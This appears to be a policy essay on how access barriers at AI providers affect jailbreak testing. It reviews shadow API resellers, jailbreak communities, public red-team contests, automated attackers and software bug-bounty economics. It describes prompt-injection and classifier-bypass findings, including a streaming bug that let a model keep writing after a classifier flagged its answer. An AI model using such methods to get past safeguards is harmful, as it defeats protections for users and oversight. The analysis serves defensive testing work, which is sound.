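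A reseller's service can also change between tests. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and repeated most of the tests 11 to 18 days later. Of 35 reseller-model pairs, seven switched between matching the official model's answers and differing from them. A service that someone checks before starting an experiment may therefore behave differently by the end.

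Paying more may offer some protection, but the evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues found differences from the official models at seven of ten cheap resellers and at two of ten that charged the official price or more. The gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and they didn't pick the resellers at random. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy, but with 24 endpoints from three services, they could have detected only a strong one.

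Zhang and colleagues' audit leaves out the other 14 services and covers only September to December 2025. They infer that researchers use shadow APIs because of high prices, payment problems and regional restrictions, but they report no survey of those researchers. Most of the researchers worked in places such as China, where some American companies don't sell access, so a lower price alone wouldn't have let them buy from the official provider. The study also doesn't report how many of the 187 papers tested safety. It shows that access barriers as a whole push researchers towards unreliable substitutes, but not how much of this is due to price.

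### Free tiers, research credits and surcharges

A free tier is the simplest way to keep hobbyists, who need only a few hundred requests, but it often leaves out the newest model. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to paying subscribers and to developers who pay by the token, and a failure found in an older free model may not exist in the new one. Giving hobbyists 200 free requests each to Fable 5.2 would cost Anthropic $4.80 per person at the official price, or $48,000 for 10,000 people. A reseller who charges 5–15% of that price would make 24 to 72 cents from each allowance. American phone codes cost about 26 cents, so resellers might still profit from collecting these allowances if a phone check were the only barrier.

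Exhaustive testing costs more, but a provider can cover it with research credits. Zhang and colleagues recommend academic pricing and sponsored access. The amounts are modest for the industry, since one $100,000 start-up credit would pay for almost 14 campaigns of 300,000 requests each.

Credits also attract fraud, as education and research programmes already have, but low resale prices make small grants a poor target. At those discounts, a reseller would get only $25 to $75 for a $500 credit, which is little reward for inventing a research project and answering questions about it. A $100,000 credit would bring in $5,000 to $15,000. A provider could therefore start with small grants that need little paperwork, and release more when the researcher shows what the first one produced. It shouldn't require a successful jailbreak, because a careful search that finds nothing is also informative.

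Prices could instead rise with volume, but this would burden exhaustive testers most, while copiers could stay on the lowest rate by splitting their requests across thousands of accounts. Batch discounts do the opposite, lowering the price for anyone with many requests to send.

Charging more for a more dangerous model doesn't separate attackers from legitimate users, since wealthy attackers can pay. Anthropic appears to control access through approval rather than price. Mythos 5.1, which only approved customers can use, has the same price per token as the public Fable 5.1.

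A better version would charge more for suspicious behaviour. Two replies to Laurie and Clayton proposed a similar scheme for email, using proof-of-work puzzles instead of fees. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed requiring a puzzle only for messages that a filter flagged as suspicious. *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (Liu, 2007) proposed hard puzzles for newcomers and recent spammers, and easy ones for senders with a clean record. In Liu's simulation, spammers spent about 349 seconds on each email and honest senders about 52. Liu assumed a filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of honest mail.

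Neither idea transfers easily to AI models. Liu could justify charging newcomers more because over 95% of email from unfamiliar addresses was malicious, but this is very unlikely to be true of new accounts at an AI company. A spam filter also rarely flags honest mail, whereas a safety classifier should flag most of what a jailbreak tester sends.

A surcharge on flagged requests might work better than a ban. Suppose each account gets 20 free flagged requests a month and then pays $1 for each further one. A programmer whom the classifier flags 15 times by mistake pays nothing. A hobbyist with 120 flagged attempts pays $100, and an attacker whose automated search is flagged 330,000 times pays about $330,000. To finish within a month without paying the surcharge, the attacker would need 16,500 accounts, as many as with a ban after 20 flags. The hobbyist keeps his account, and the provider could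 waive his $100 if he registers as a tester. But like a ban, the surcharge wouldn't stop a criminal who already has a working jailbreak, and if he uses a stolen key, the victim pays the surcharge too.

Discounts don't help researchers in countries the provider doesn't serve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these researchers work with a co-author in a supported country, who sends the requests through the official API. This ensures that the results come from the model named in the paper, but the researchers have to find a willing colleague abroad and wait for that colleague to test each new idea.

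## What jailbreak communities and open competitions find

How much a provider loses by turning testers away depends on what they would have found and whether the provider would have heard about it. Some of the evidence comes from jailbreaks people have posted online and from open contests, whose organisers have recorded millions of attacks.

### Where jailbreakers gather and what they share

Soon after ChatGPT's launch, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave. They included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who kept the inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had doctorates, and at least four had no degree. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and one hoped someone would hire him to do it. Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested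 the models openly.

They met on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, where they copied and improved each other's prompts. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Someone who spends an afternoon on a jailbreak seems unlikely to wait two weeks for permission to try it.

Inie and her co-authors found these people through public posts, so the interviews don't cover anyone who keeps jailbreaks secret. The interviews also rely on participants' own accounts of their motives. A more recent survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, found that jailbreaking was most common among people who had just started using chatbots and people who had used them longest. A barrier at sign-up may therefore stop some jailbreakers before they try anything.

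In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 14 sources, mostly Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 632 shared only one prompt, while 28 kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared about nine each.

One-time posters thus supplied up to 45% of the prompts, and the 28 persistent accounts about 18%. But many prompts were variants of a few popular ones, so it's impossible to tell from post counts who had the original idea. A one-time poster may have found something new or just changed a name in a friend's prompt.

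### How finds reach providers

A provider can learn from a public forum without receiving a report. When Shen and colleagues tried their prompts on OpenAI's November 2023 version of ChatGPT, 71% of them worked less than a tenth of the time, which suggests that OpenAI had added a safeguard against them. But when the researchers reworded a tenth of the text in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

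Private servers are harder to monitor than public platforms. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to spread from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Some of its users had asked others to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection.

Formal reports don't always get a reply either. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to five organisations. By the time they submitted their paper, LMSYS, which made the Vicuna model, had acknowledged the findings, and the website FlowGPT was investigating. If a research team gets so little response, a hobbyist may reasonably decide that reporting isn't worth the trouble.

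Some of the public forums have since closed. Reddit shut down r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025, when it had over 229,000 members, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). The forum had 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* attributes the closure to Reddit's own policies rather than an outside legal demand. PiunikaWeb also reported that X was changing its terms to make jailbreaking a punishable offence.

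There seems to be no study of where the members went. If they moved to private servers, providers may now hear about new jailbreaks months later than they used to. If most stopped jailbreaking, providers have lost some testers, but casual misusers have also lost an easy place to find a working prompt.

### The large open contests

Contests are more informative because the organisers see failed attempts as well as successes. In almost all ten levels of HackAPrompt, an early contest, the aim was to make a model print one fixed sentence. Inie and colleagues wondered whether this goal had shaped the strategies people used. Later contests set tasks closer to real misuse.

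The largest open competition with published results ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 models acting as AI agents, with access to tools such as a shopping site or a database of medical records. The contest had 44 scenarios, including one in which participants tried to make a medical clerk agent reveal another patient's records. An automated judge scored each attempt, and participants could appeal to human experts. Participants repeatedly succeeded against every model in every scenario.

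*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor contest that ran for three weeks in late 2025. An attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from its user. The third contest in the table is Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, in which people tried to get past its safety classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons.

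| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan and AI Security Institute, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | $171,800 |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | About 272,000 | 8,648 | $40,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | 339 | Over 300,000 | Four entries passed all eight levels | $55,000 |

All three were open to the public. Participants in the Gray Swan contests used the firm's website, so they didn't have to meet each provider's sign-up rules, and they didn't know which company's model they were attacking. The contests removed most barriers to access and also offered a reward.

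About 3% of attempts succeeded in each Gray Swan contest, but the rate varied widely by model and attack method. In late 2025, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the spring contest, participants succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they typed to the agent directly and in 27.1% when they used prompt injection.

An attacker can carry out a prompt injection without an account by putting instructions in an email and waiting for somebody else's agent to open it. The attacker may want an account for practice, but a similar agent elsewhere might be enough. Honest testers need access to the agent itself to show that the attack works, so an access barrier could hinder them more than it hinders the attacker.

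Gray Swan has since repeated its contest several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. NIST, the US standards agency, calls such contests a unique way to assess security under adversarial pressure. Its AI centre helped with the late 2025 study.

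### A few people find most of it

In the late 2025 contest, the 50 most active participants produced about 88% of the successful attacks, averaging roughly 150 each. The other 414 averaged between two and three. In the spring contest, Gray Swan paid 161 people, so more than nine in ten participants won nothing. That contest also had a prize category for first-timers and offered the top ten fast-tracked job interviews with Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute.

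Because of this concentration, the number of people a barrier turns away is a poor guide to how many failures go unfound as a result. The table below uses the participants from late 2025, but the shares turned away are invented.

| Less active participants turned away | Top 50 turned away | People lost | Successful attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 253 | 16% |
| 10% | 60% | 71 | 54% |

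The second case could arise if many of the best testers used pseudonyms or lived in countries the provider didn't serve. Nobody seems to have published how many top participants could pass an identity check, or how many had formal qualifications. Anthropic named the winners of its challenge but didn't give their credentials.

The most valuable finds may depend on even fewer people. Dziemian and colleagues found five templates that worked in several scenarios and on several models with only small changes to the wording. One worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five came from one participant each, and nine people contributed to the fifth.

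If a barrier had turned away half the participants at random, each of the four templates with a single contributor would have had a 50% chance of being lost. The template with nine contributors would have been lost only if all nine had been turned away, a chance of one in 512. This fits the discovery formula's prediction for rare flaws.

However, the researchers grouped attacks by how similar their text was. If two people exploited the same weakness in different words, this method would count their attacks as unrelated. It would also tend to group together everything one person wrote from the same template. More than one person may therefore have found some of the four weaknesses.

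The same problem affects the data on duplicates. Successful attacks kept arriving at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, but the organisers removed an attack only if it exactly matched an earlier one on the same model and scenario. A participant who changed a few words, or moved an attack to a new scenario, scored again. The steady rate therefore shows that people hadn't run out of ways to score, but not how many different flaws they found or whether more people would have kept finding new ones just as fast. None of these contests reports how often two people independently found the same flaw.

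Organisers can encourage people to try problems that others have failed to solve. Microsoft's (2025) contest, which drew 621 participants and 370,724 submissions for a $10,000 prize pool, gave bonus points for levels that few teams solved. A provider worried about rare failures could use the same rule, since a prize for the total number of successes encourages people to repeat whatever already works.

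### Open and invited testing compared

Anthropic has tested similar defences with a selected group and with the public, and these two events are the closest thing to a direct comparison of selected and open access. For the selected group, it received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. Only 183 of them became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three of those queries.

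| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated hours of attack | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

One universal jailbreak found by the public and none by the experts is very weak evidence that either group was better at finding them. If both groups found universal jailbreaks at the same rate, one every 3,700 hours on average, a group working for 4,720 hours would still find none about 28% of the time.

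The defences also differed. The invited testers faced a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to deploy. The public challenge seems to have used an updated version that refused far fewer harmless requests. Public participants could have their answers graded automatically as they went, while invited testers submitted a report and, for most of the programme, got one retry after feedback.

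However, the public event gathered nearly as many hours of testing in a week as the invited one did in two months, although its participants averaged about 11 hours each, compared with 26 for the invited testers. Anthropic appears to have counted only people who answered the first question, so more may have tried. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. If the challenge had ended then, Anthropic might have reported that thousands of hours of public testing had found no universal jailbreak.

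The invited testers did useful work, filing 113 reports, many of which unlocked some of the questions. Only four reports unlocked the hardest question, while more than 30 unlocked the easiest, so the group covered some weaknesses many times over and barely reached others. One apparent universal jailbreak had benefited from a bug that let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic hadn't asked for faults of this kind, and a test of the classifier alone would have missed it.

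Free access also attracts people who want it for purposes other than testing. In a later bounty, Anthropic counted queries only from users whose requests the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, because the others might not have been testing it. This is a reasonable way to measure testing effort, and honest participants don't have to do anything extra, as they would with a check before they start.

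A provider can use both invited groups and public events. An invited group can test a system that isn't ready for release and can work on sensitive material under agreed rules. A public event brings in people the provider wouldn't have known to invite. Anthropic could have checked how well its selection worked by giving the same system to some of the 395 applicants it didn't invite and comparing the results.

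### Attacks that carry over to other models

If attacks on one model usually worked on the others, a tester turned away by one company could do much the same good by testing another company's model. The late 2025 contest suggests that this depends on which model the tester leaves and which one he moves to. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model.

The 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. The attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zou and colleagues had found the same general pattern in the spring contest.

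If a barrier pushes hobbyists towards open-weight models, the provider may therefore lose most of what it could have learned from them about its own models. Hobbyists could develop stronger attacks on a model with weak safeguards, but they would have little reason to continue once a simple attack had worked, and no way to tell which attacks would succeed against better safeguards.

A misuser who obtains a jailbreak for the best-defended model can probably use it on weaker ones too, so a jailbreak found in one company's model concerns every company. Under the late 2025 contest's sharing terms, each company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while the British and American government institutes received the full set. OpenAI would not have received the attacks on Opus 4.5 under these terms, although at least 44% of them worked on OpenAI's models.

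These transfer rates are somewhat uncertain. There were only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5, and a few people may have written most of them. Attacks also sometimes failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally broken, so a single failure on another model doesn't prove an attack can't work there.

### Automated attackers

Losing human testers would matter less if cheap AI testers could find the same failures. A provider can run large numbers of automated attacks on its own servers without giving outsiders access to the model.

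*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) suggests that this can work. It used one AI model to attack Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed. The best type of attack succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8% of the harmful goals, depending on the model. The campaign produced 3,217 confirmed harmful answers cheaply and without a human expert.

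*Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two other automated attackers, which train a model to write prompt injections, had no success against frontier models. Such systems learn only from attacks that work, so they can't improve if every attempt fails. A person can often tell that a failed attempt came close and build on it, which may be one reason contest participants keep succeeding where these systems don't.

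*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) likewise tried several published attack techniques on newer models, and none of 40 attempts worked. But by the 3/n rule, 40 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 7.5%, and human participants in the late 2025 contest succeeded no more often than that against most models.

Some automated attackers are much stronger. The AI Security Institute's cheap automated search broke two companies' classifiers, though experts had to design it. *Climbing the Hill* also mentions that an internal OpenAI model, described in *GPT-Red* (2026), succeeded against frontier models. OpenAI can use this model to make up for lost testers, but outsiders who want to check OpenAI's work can't use it.

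Automated tests can also leave a provider too confident if they only repeat known methods. Before its public challenge, Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, including many of the best attacks known at the time, against its updated classifiers. 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. In the public challenge, one jailbreak unlocked all eight questions, which a success rate over separate prompts can't reveal.

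No study seems to have tested a human crowd and an automated attacker on the same target with the same budget and scoring. The published rates can't be compared directly, because the contest figures count successes per attempt, while the study of Fable 5 counts goals that the attacker eventually reached, sometimes after many attempts. The distinction between human and automated attacks is also fading, since some of Anthropic's invited testers used other language models to help write their attacks.

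For now, the sensible use of automation is to test known kinds of attack thoroughly and check fixes, so that people can look for new kinds of attack. A provider could also train its automated attackers on successful human attacks, which would give them the early successes they lack. If that works, a few inventive testers could become more valuable, because each attack they found would lead to many others.

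### From contests to ordinary access

A contest shows what people can find when access is free and there is a prize, but not how many of them would have tested the model without the prize or how many an identity check would have stopped. Anthropic's public challenge paid an average of about $15 per hour of attack, but all the money went to four entries, and Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day. The first full success came after the announcement, which may reflect the money, the extra time or both.

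Contest organisers also make some attacks easier. In the late 2025 contest, participants could see the agent's whole conversation and the exact harmful action they had to cause. The organisers had also asked companies to turn off the classifiers that normally provide extra protection. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the success rates they measured as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. A real attacker would have to find out more without help, but could also take longer and adapt over several turns, which the contest didn't allow.

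What happens to a jailbreak after it is found matters as much as who finds it. The organisers of that contest released only 95 of the attacks, all against an open-weight model, and none of these had worked on any closed model. A jailbreak posted on a forum also reaches people who would misuse it, and one of the most effective prompts that Shen and colleagues tested had been online for more than 240 days.

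No study appears to have changed only how hard it is to get access and measured the effect on what testers found. A contest could do this by randomly assigning entrants to two groups and requiring an identity check in only one. The organisers would have to keep counting people who refused the check as members of their group, since losing them is part of the effect the contest is meant to measure.

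The experiment would need many rounds. Suppose each round produced four templates that only one person finds, as in late 2025. Without a check, each group would find two on average. If the check halved this in one group, the difference in a single round would be two against one, which could easily be chance. Organisers would need about a dozen rounds to have an even chance of a statistically clear result. At $40,000 a round, the prizes would cost $480,000, less than three times what the spring 2025 contest paid out in a month.

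## What software bug hunting shows about numbers, rewards and repair

None of the jailbreak contests reported how often two people independently found the same flaw. Software security has better records of this, partly because its researchers have long argued about whether looking for flaws does any good. That depends on how often attackers would have found the flaws that honest people report. An AI provider has to judge this too when it decides how many testers it can do without.

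### Rescorla's case against looking

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), pointed out that reporting a software flaw can cause harm. When a vendor publishes a repair, attackers learn about the flaw and can use it against everyone who hasn't installed the repair yet, and people often take months to install it. The harm from these attacks is C_pub. If attackers find the flaw first, they can also exploit it secretly until the vendor hears about it, and this additional harm is C_priv.

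Someone who finds a flaw and reports it therefore brings about C_pub. If he keeps quiet, no harm follows unless an attacker later finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p. Reporting reduces the expected harm only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

p has to exceed 50% if secret attacks do as much harm as public ones, and 91% if they do a tenth as much. Rescorla thought secret attacks probably did less harm, because fewer attackers know about the flaw and heavy use soon reveals it.

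Rescorla had no direct measurement of p, so he looked at whether flaws were running out. Two hunters will often find the same flaw if a program has few left, but seldom if the supply is practically endless. Using a public database, he found no statistically clear decline in discoveries for any of four operating systems. He then pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs, in a way he expected to exaggerate any decline, and still got a half-life of around three years.

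Rescorla argued that even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, people would rather suffer the harm later than now. Economists express this preference as an annual discount rate. At rates of 3% to 12%, discovery by an attacker would have to be 12% to 52% more harmful than an honest report to make reporting worthwhile, and he doubted that it was.

A reader of an earlier version of Rescorla (2004) objected that, in his experience, other people tended to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the rate of rediscovery was "an open question".

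Rescorla's argument is much weaker for an AI model that runs on its provider's own servers. He noted that the calculation changes if a vendor can repair flaws without disclosing them. An AI provider can do that, and its users don't have to install anything, so C_pub is close to zero for that model. Reporting then reduces harm at any value of p above zero, though not by much if p is tiny. But a tester who publishes a jailbreak can still cause the kind of harm that worried Rescorla, because the same jailbreak may work on other companies' models, and nobody can force a repair on people who have downloaded an open-weight model.

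### Whether flaws become scarcer

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested Rescorla's claim on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They reasoned that if flaws weren't becoming scarcer there, they probably weren't in less careful projects either. They collected 140 flaws from seven and a half years of reports and searched old versions of the code to find when each flaw first appeared. Rescorla's database was unreliable on this point because it sometimes omitted older versions that had the same flaw.

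Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in the version the study began with. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. Ozment and Schechter estimated that hunters had found about two-thirds of the original flaws by the end. But progress was slow, as the median original flaw survived for at least 2.6 years.

The records don't show how many people were looking, so hunters losing interest in old code could explain part of the decline. But in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser, and found that both had become more secure.

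Persistent searching therefore seems able to make flaws scarcer in a program that keeps its old code. At least 61% of OpenBSD's code was unchanged at the end of Ozment and Schechter's study. AI models change faster. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and was selling Fable 5.2 by November. Repairs to a separate safety classifier might carry over from one model to the next, but a provider that has to start again with each model may never see the slow gains that OpenBSD's developers saw.

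### How often two people find the same flaw

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured rediscovery directly in *Taking Stock*, using 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it independently.

| Software | Flaws | Rediscovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
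| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The rates depend heavily on how researchers count. Herr and his co-authors published higher figures for Chrome and Firefox in July 2017. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) acknowledges that the earlier work relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database. Google's own testing software had generated many of those duplicates, and others were repeat reports from one person. The table gives the corrected figures.

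The corrected rates are probably still too low, because hardly anyone reports a flaw once it is public, and criminals don't report theirs at all. Some projects also fail to record second reports. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher. But some second reports may not have been independent, since bug hunters follow each other's work and look in the same places.

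*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) reports a much lower rate. Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, obtained records of 207 flaws, and the programs that exploited them, from a private group whose work resembles that of a government hacking team. In a typical year, other people independently found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws the group was keeping secret. The figure was 0.87% for a typical 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years.

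The two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart's RAND study looked at flaws that a skilled group had found and kept for use in attacks, and these may be unusually hard to find. Herr and colleagues looked at whatever flaws people reported to vendors, and any two parties could count as the finders. They studied only open source software, whose code anyone can read, while most of the flaws in the RAND study were in closed products. The RAND sample was also small. According to Herr and colleagues, it had reliable dates for only about 127 flaws.

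The most serious flaws may also be rediscovered less often than others. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that its rediscovery rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% for the next category. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) later measured rediscovery in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, but described research on rediscovery as sparse.

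### What these rates mean for a barrier

A low rate of rediscovery strengthens the case for a barrier in one way and weakens it in another. Attackers will seldom find the flaws that excluded testers would have reported, so each missing report does little harm. But the remaining testers will seldom find those flaws either, so the provider can't rely on them to replace the missing reports. With a high rate, the remaining testers replace more of those reports, but attackers also find more of the same flaws.

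If a barrier kept 100 reports of different flaws from reaching a provider, somebody else would find about six of those flaws within a year at RAND's rate, or about 22 at Android's. If hostile users were the first to find a quarter of these, they would gain one or two flaws in the first case and five or six in the second. A barrier that prevented a lot of ordinary misuse could easily be worth that loss. The quarter is an assumption, however, and neither study measured how often criminals find flaws that honest people have found.

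A low rate is also ambiguous. Ablon suggests that flaws might be so numerous that two people seldom find the same one, or so hard to find that few people find any. Repairing one of many flaws barely slows an attacker, who will soon find another. If flaws are hard to find, each repair removes one of only a few openings, and losing a skilled tester matters more. A provider can tell which is true by measuring how many hours its testers take to find each new flaw.

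The overlap between two groups' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose a provider's staff find 40 flaws, and outsiders working separately find 50, including ten that the staff also found. The outsiders found a quarter of the staff's flaws. If they found a quarter of all flaws, the total is 200, and 120 are undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws first.

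The provider should also match the rate to how long its repairs take. In Chrome and Android, about two-thirds of the rediscoveries within a year came in the first month. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, a provider that takes a month to repair one is exposed to most of a year's risk of rediscovery. Repairing it in two days would avoid most of that risk.

### What bounties buy

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, compared the bounties for two browsers over three years.

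| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Bounties | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of repaired flaws that came from the programme | 28% | 24% |

Each programme paid about $190,000 a year in rewards. A single employee on that budget would have had to find about 167 flaws a year to match Chrome's programme. Finifter and colleagues concluded that both programmes compared well with hiring full-time researchers. The $190,000 excludes the cost of the staff a company needs to read reports and reject the bad ones.

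Chrome paid much less per flaw than Firefox, possibly because it offered mostly small rewards with a chance of a large one, while Firefox paid a fixed amount. In both programmes the typical recipient had received only one reward, and few earned close to a salary.

Higher rewards may not make up for the people a barrier turns away. Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed HackerOne data and estimated a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, so a 10% higher reward brings only 1% to 2% more valid reports. If a barrier loses a provider 20% of its reports, the people who remain must submit 25% more to make up the difference. To get that increase, the provider would have to triple its rewards at an elasticity of 0.2, or multiply them by about nine at 0.1. These are large extrapolations from a study of software, but they suggest that making access easier is usually cheaper than paying more.

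Paying the same people to search for longer also has limits. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in any one of them. In their model, a researcher who has found a flaw goes on to find another with probability β, and otherwise finds no more. The average number of flaws per researcher, counting the first, is

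1 / (1 − β)

If β is 0.8, for example, each researcher would find about five flaws. Ten researchers would find about 50 between them, and the programme would need new people to find many more. Maillart and colleagues' explanation is that each person has particular skills and habits of thought, and so notices flaws that others miss. They found that the number of flaws rose more than proportionally with the number of researchers. That may be partly because a programme with many easy flaws attracts more people.

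The rate of new finds also falls after a programme opens, roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. A programme that confirms 40 flaws in its first week can expect about ten in its 32nd. Programmes vary a lot, and Twitter's rate of discovery hardly fell. Part of the decline comes from researchers leaving for newly opened programmes, where they are more likely to find something. A provider that admits one group of testers and never adds to it should therefore expect fewer reports over time, even if the model still has many flaws.

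Some researchers recommend small, invitation-only programmes, because skilled hunters then know that less skilled ones won't take their rewards. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) objects that this differs little from hiring a consultancy, and that newcomers can't earn an invitation if they have no chance to build a reputation. Trail of Bits is a security consultancy, so it benefits if companies choose an audit instead. But newcomers do face this problem, and it is worse if Maillart and colleagues are right that a programme depends on new people.

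### When reports outrun repair

More participants also send more bad reports. Language models have made it easy to write a long, plausible description of a flaw that doesn't exist, and somebody has to read it.

Curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has only a small team of maintainers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026 to discourage false reports. He wrote on his blog that more than 15% of reports used to be genuine, but fewer than 5% were in 2025. If each report takes an hour to check, the time needed to find one real flaw rose from less than seven hours to more than 20.

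A surge in reports can reduce the number of flaws a team repairs, even when more real flaws are reported. Suppose a team can check 50 reports a week. It used to receive 40, eight of them real, and it confirmed all eight. Now it receives 200, 16 of them real. If the staff pick reports at random, they check a quarter of them and confirm about four flaws. That is about half as many as before, roughly the drop the team would see if it lost half its original testers.

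Curl responded by removing the reward. Sridhar and Ng's low elasticity estimate suggests that many serious researchers would keep reporting without one, while people who invent flaws in the hope of easy money no longer have a reason to send them. But the estimate comes from changes in the size of rewards, so it may not hold when there is no reward at all. Some good researchers also need the income.

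A provider can often filter reports more selectively than sign-ups, because a report contains evidence. A hobbyist and a password thief look alike at sign-up, but once somebody submits a jailbreak, the provider can run the prompt and see whether it works. If a jailbreak works only one time in 20, 59 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success and would cost about $1.40 at 2.4 cents per request. Checking a claimed software flaw, by contrast, can take an expert hours. Experts may still have to judge whether the model's answer is dangerous, for instance when it describes a chemical process, but automated runs can remove many worthless reports before anyone reads them.

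Maintainers also need time to repair confirmed flaws. In November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the public ledger where Anthropic lists software flaws its models have found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. Some reports may be recent, and maintainers may have repaired flaws that the ledger doesn't yet show as fixed. Even so, Anthropic can find flaws faster by adding machines, but that doesn't give maintainers more time to repair them.

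Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of security repairs at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. This is consistent with staffing limiting repairs, although Mozilla may also have assigned more people when there was more to repair.

The slowest step therefore determines how much extra testers help. If outsiders send 16 real reports a week, but staff can confirm only 10 and engineers can repair only 4, then doubling the number of testers or hiring more people to read reports adds no repairs. The provider would do better to hire engineers, or to have its staff look for the most dangerous reports first. An unrepaired report still has some value, because the provider can search its traffic for the jailbreak and ban accounts that use it. But a long list of working jailbreaks would also attract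 thieves.

### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

The people in these studies didn't need permission to look for bugs, because anyone, including criminals, could download Firefox or OpenBSD and attack a copy at home. The studies therefore show what happens when a company invites or pays more people to examine something they can already access, but none measured what happens when a company keeps people out. An AI provider can make searching harder for attackers, which software vendors mostly can't do, so it has more to gain from a barrier than the software evidence suggests.

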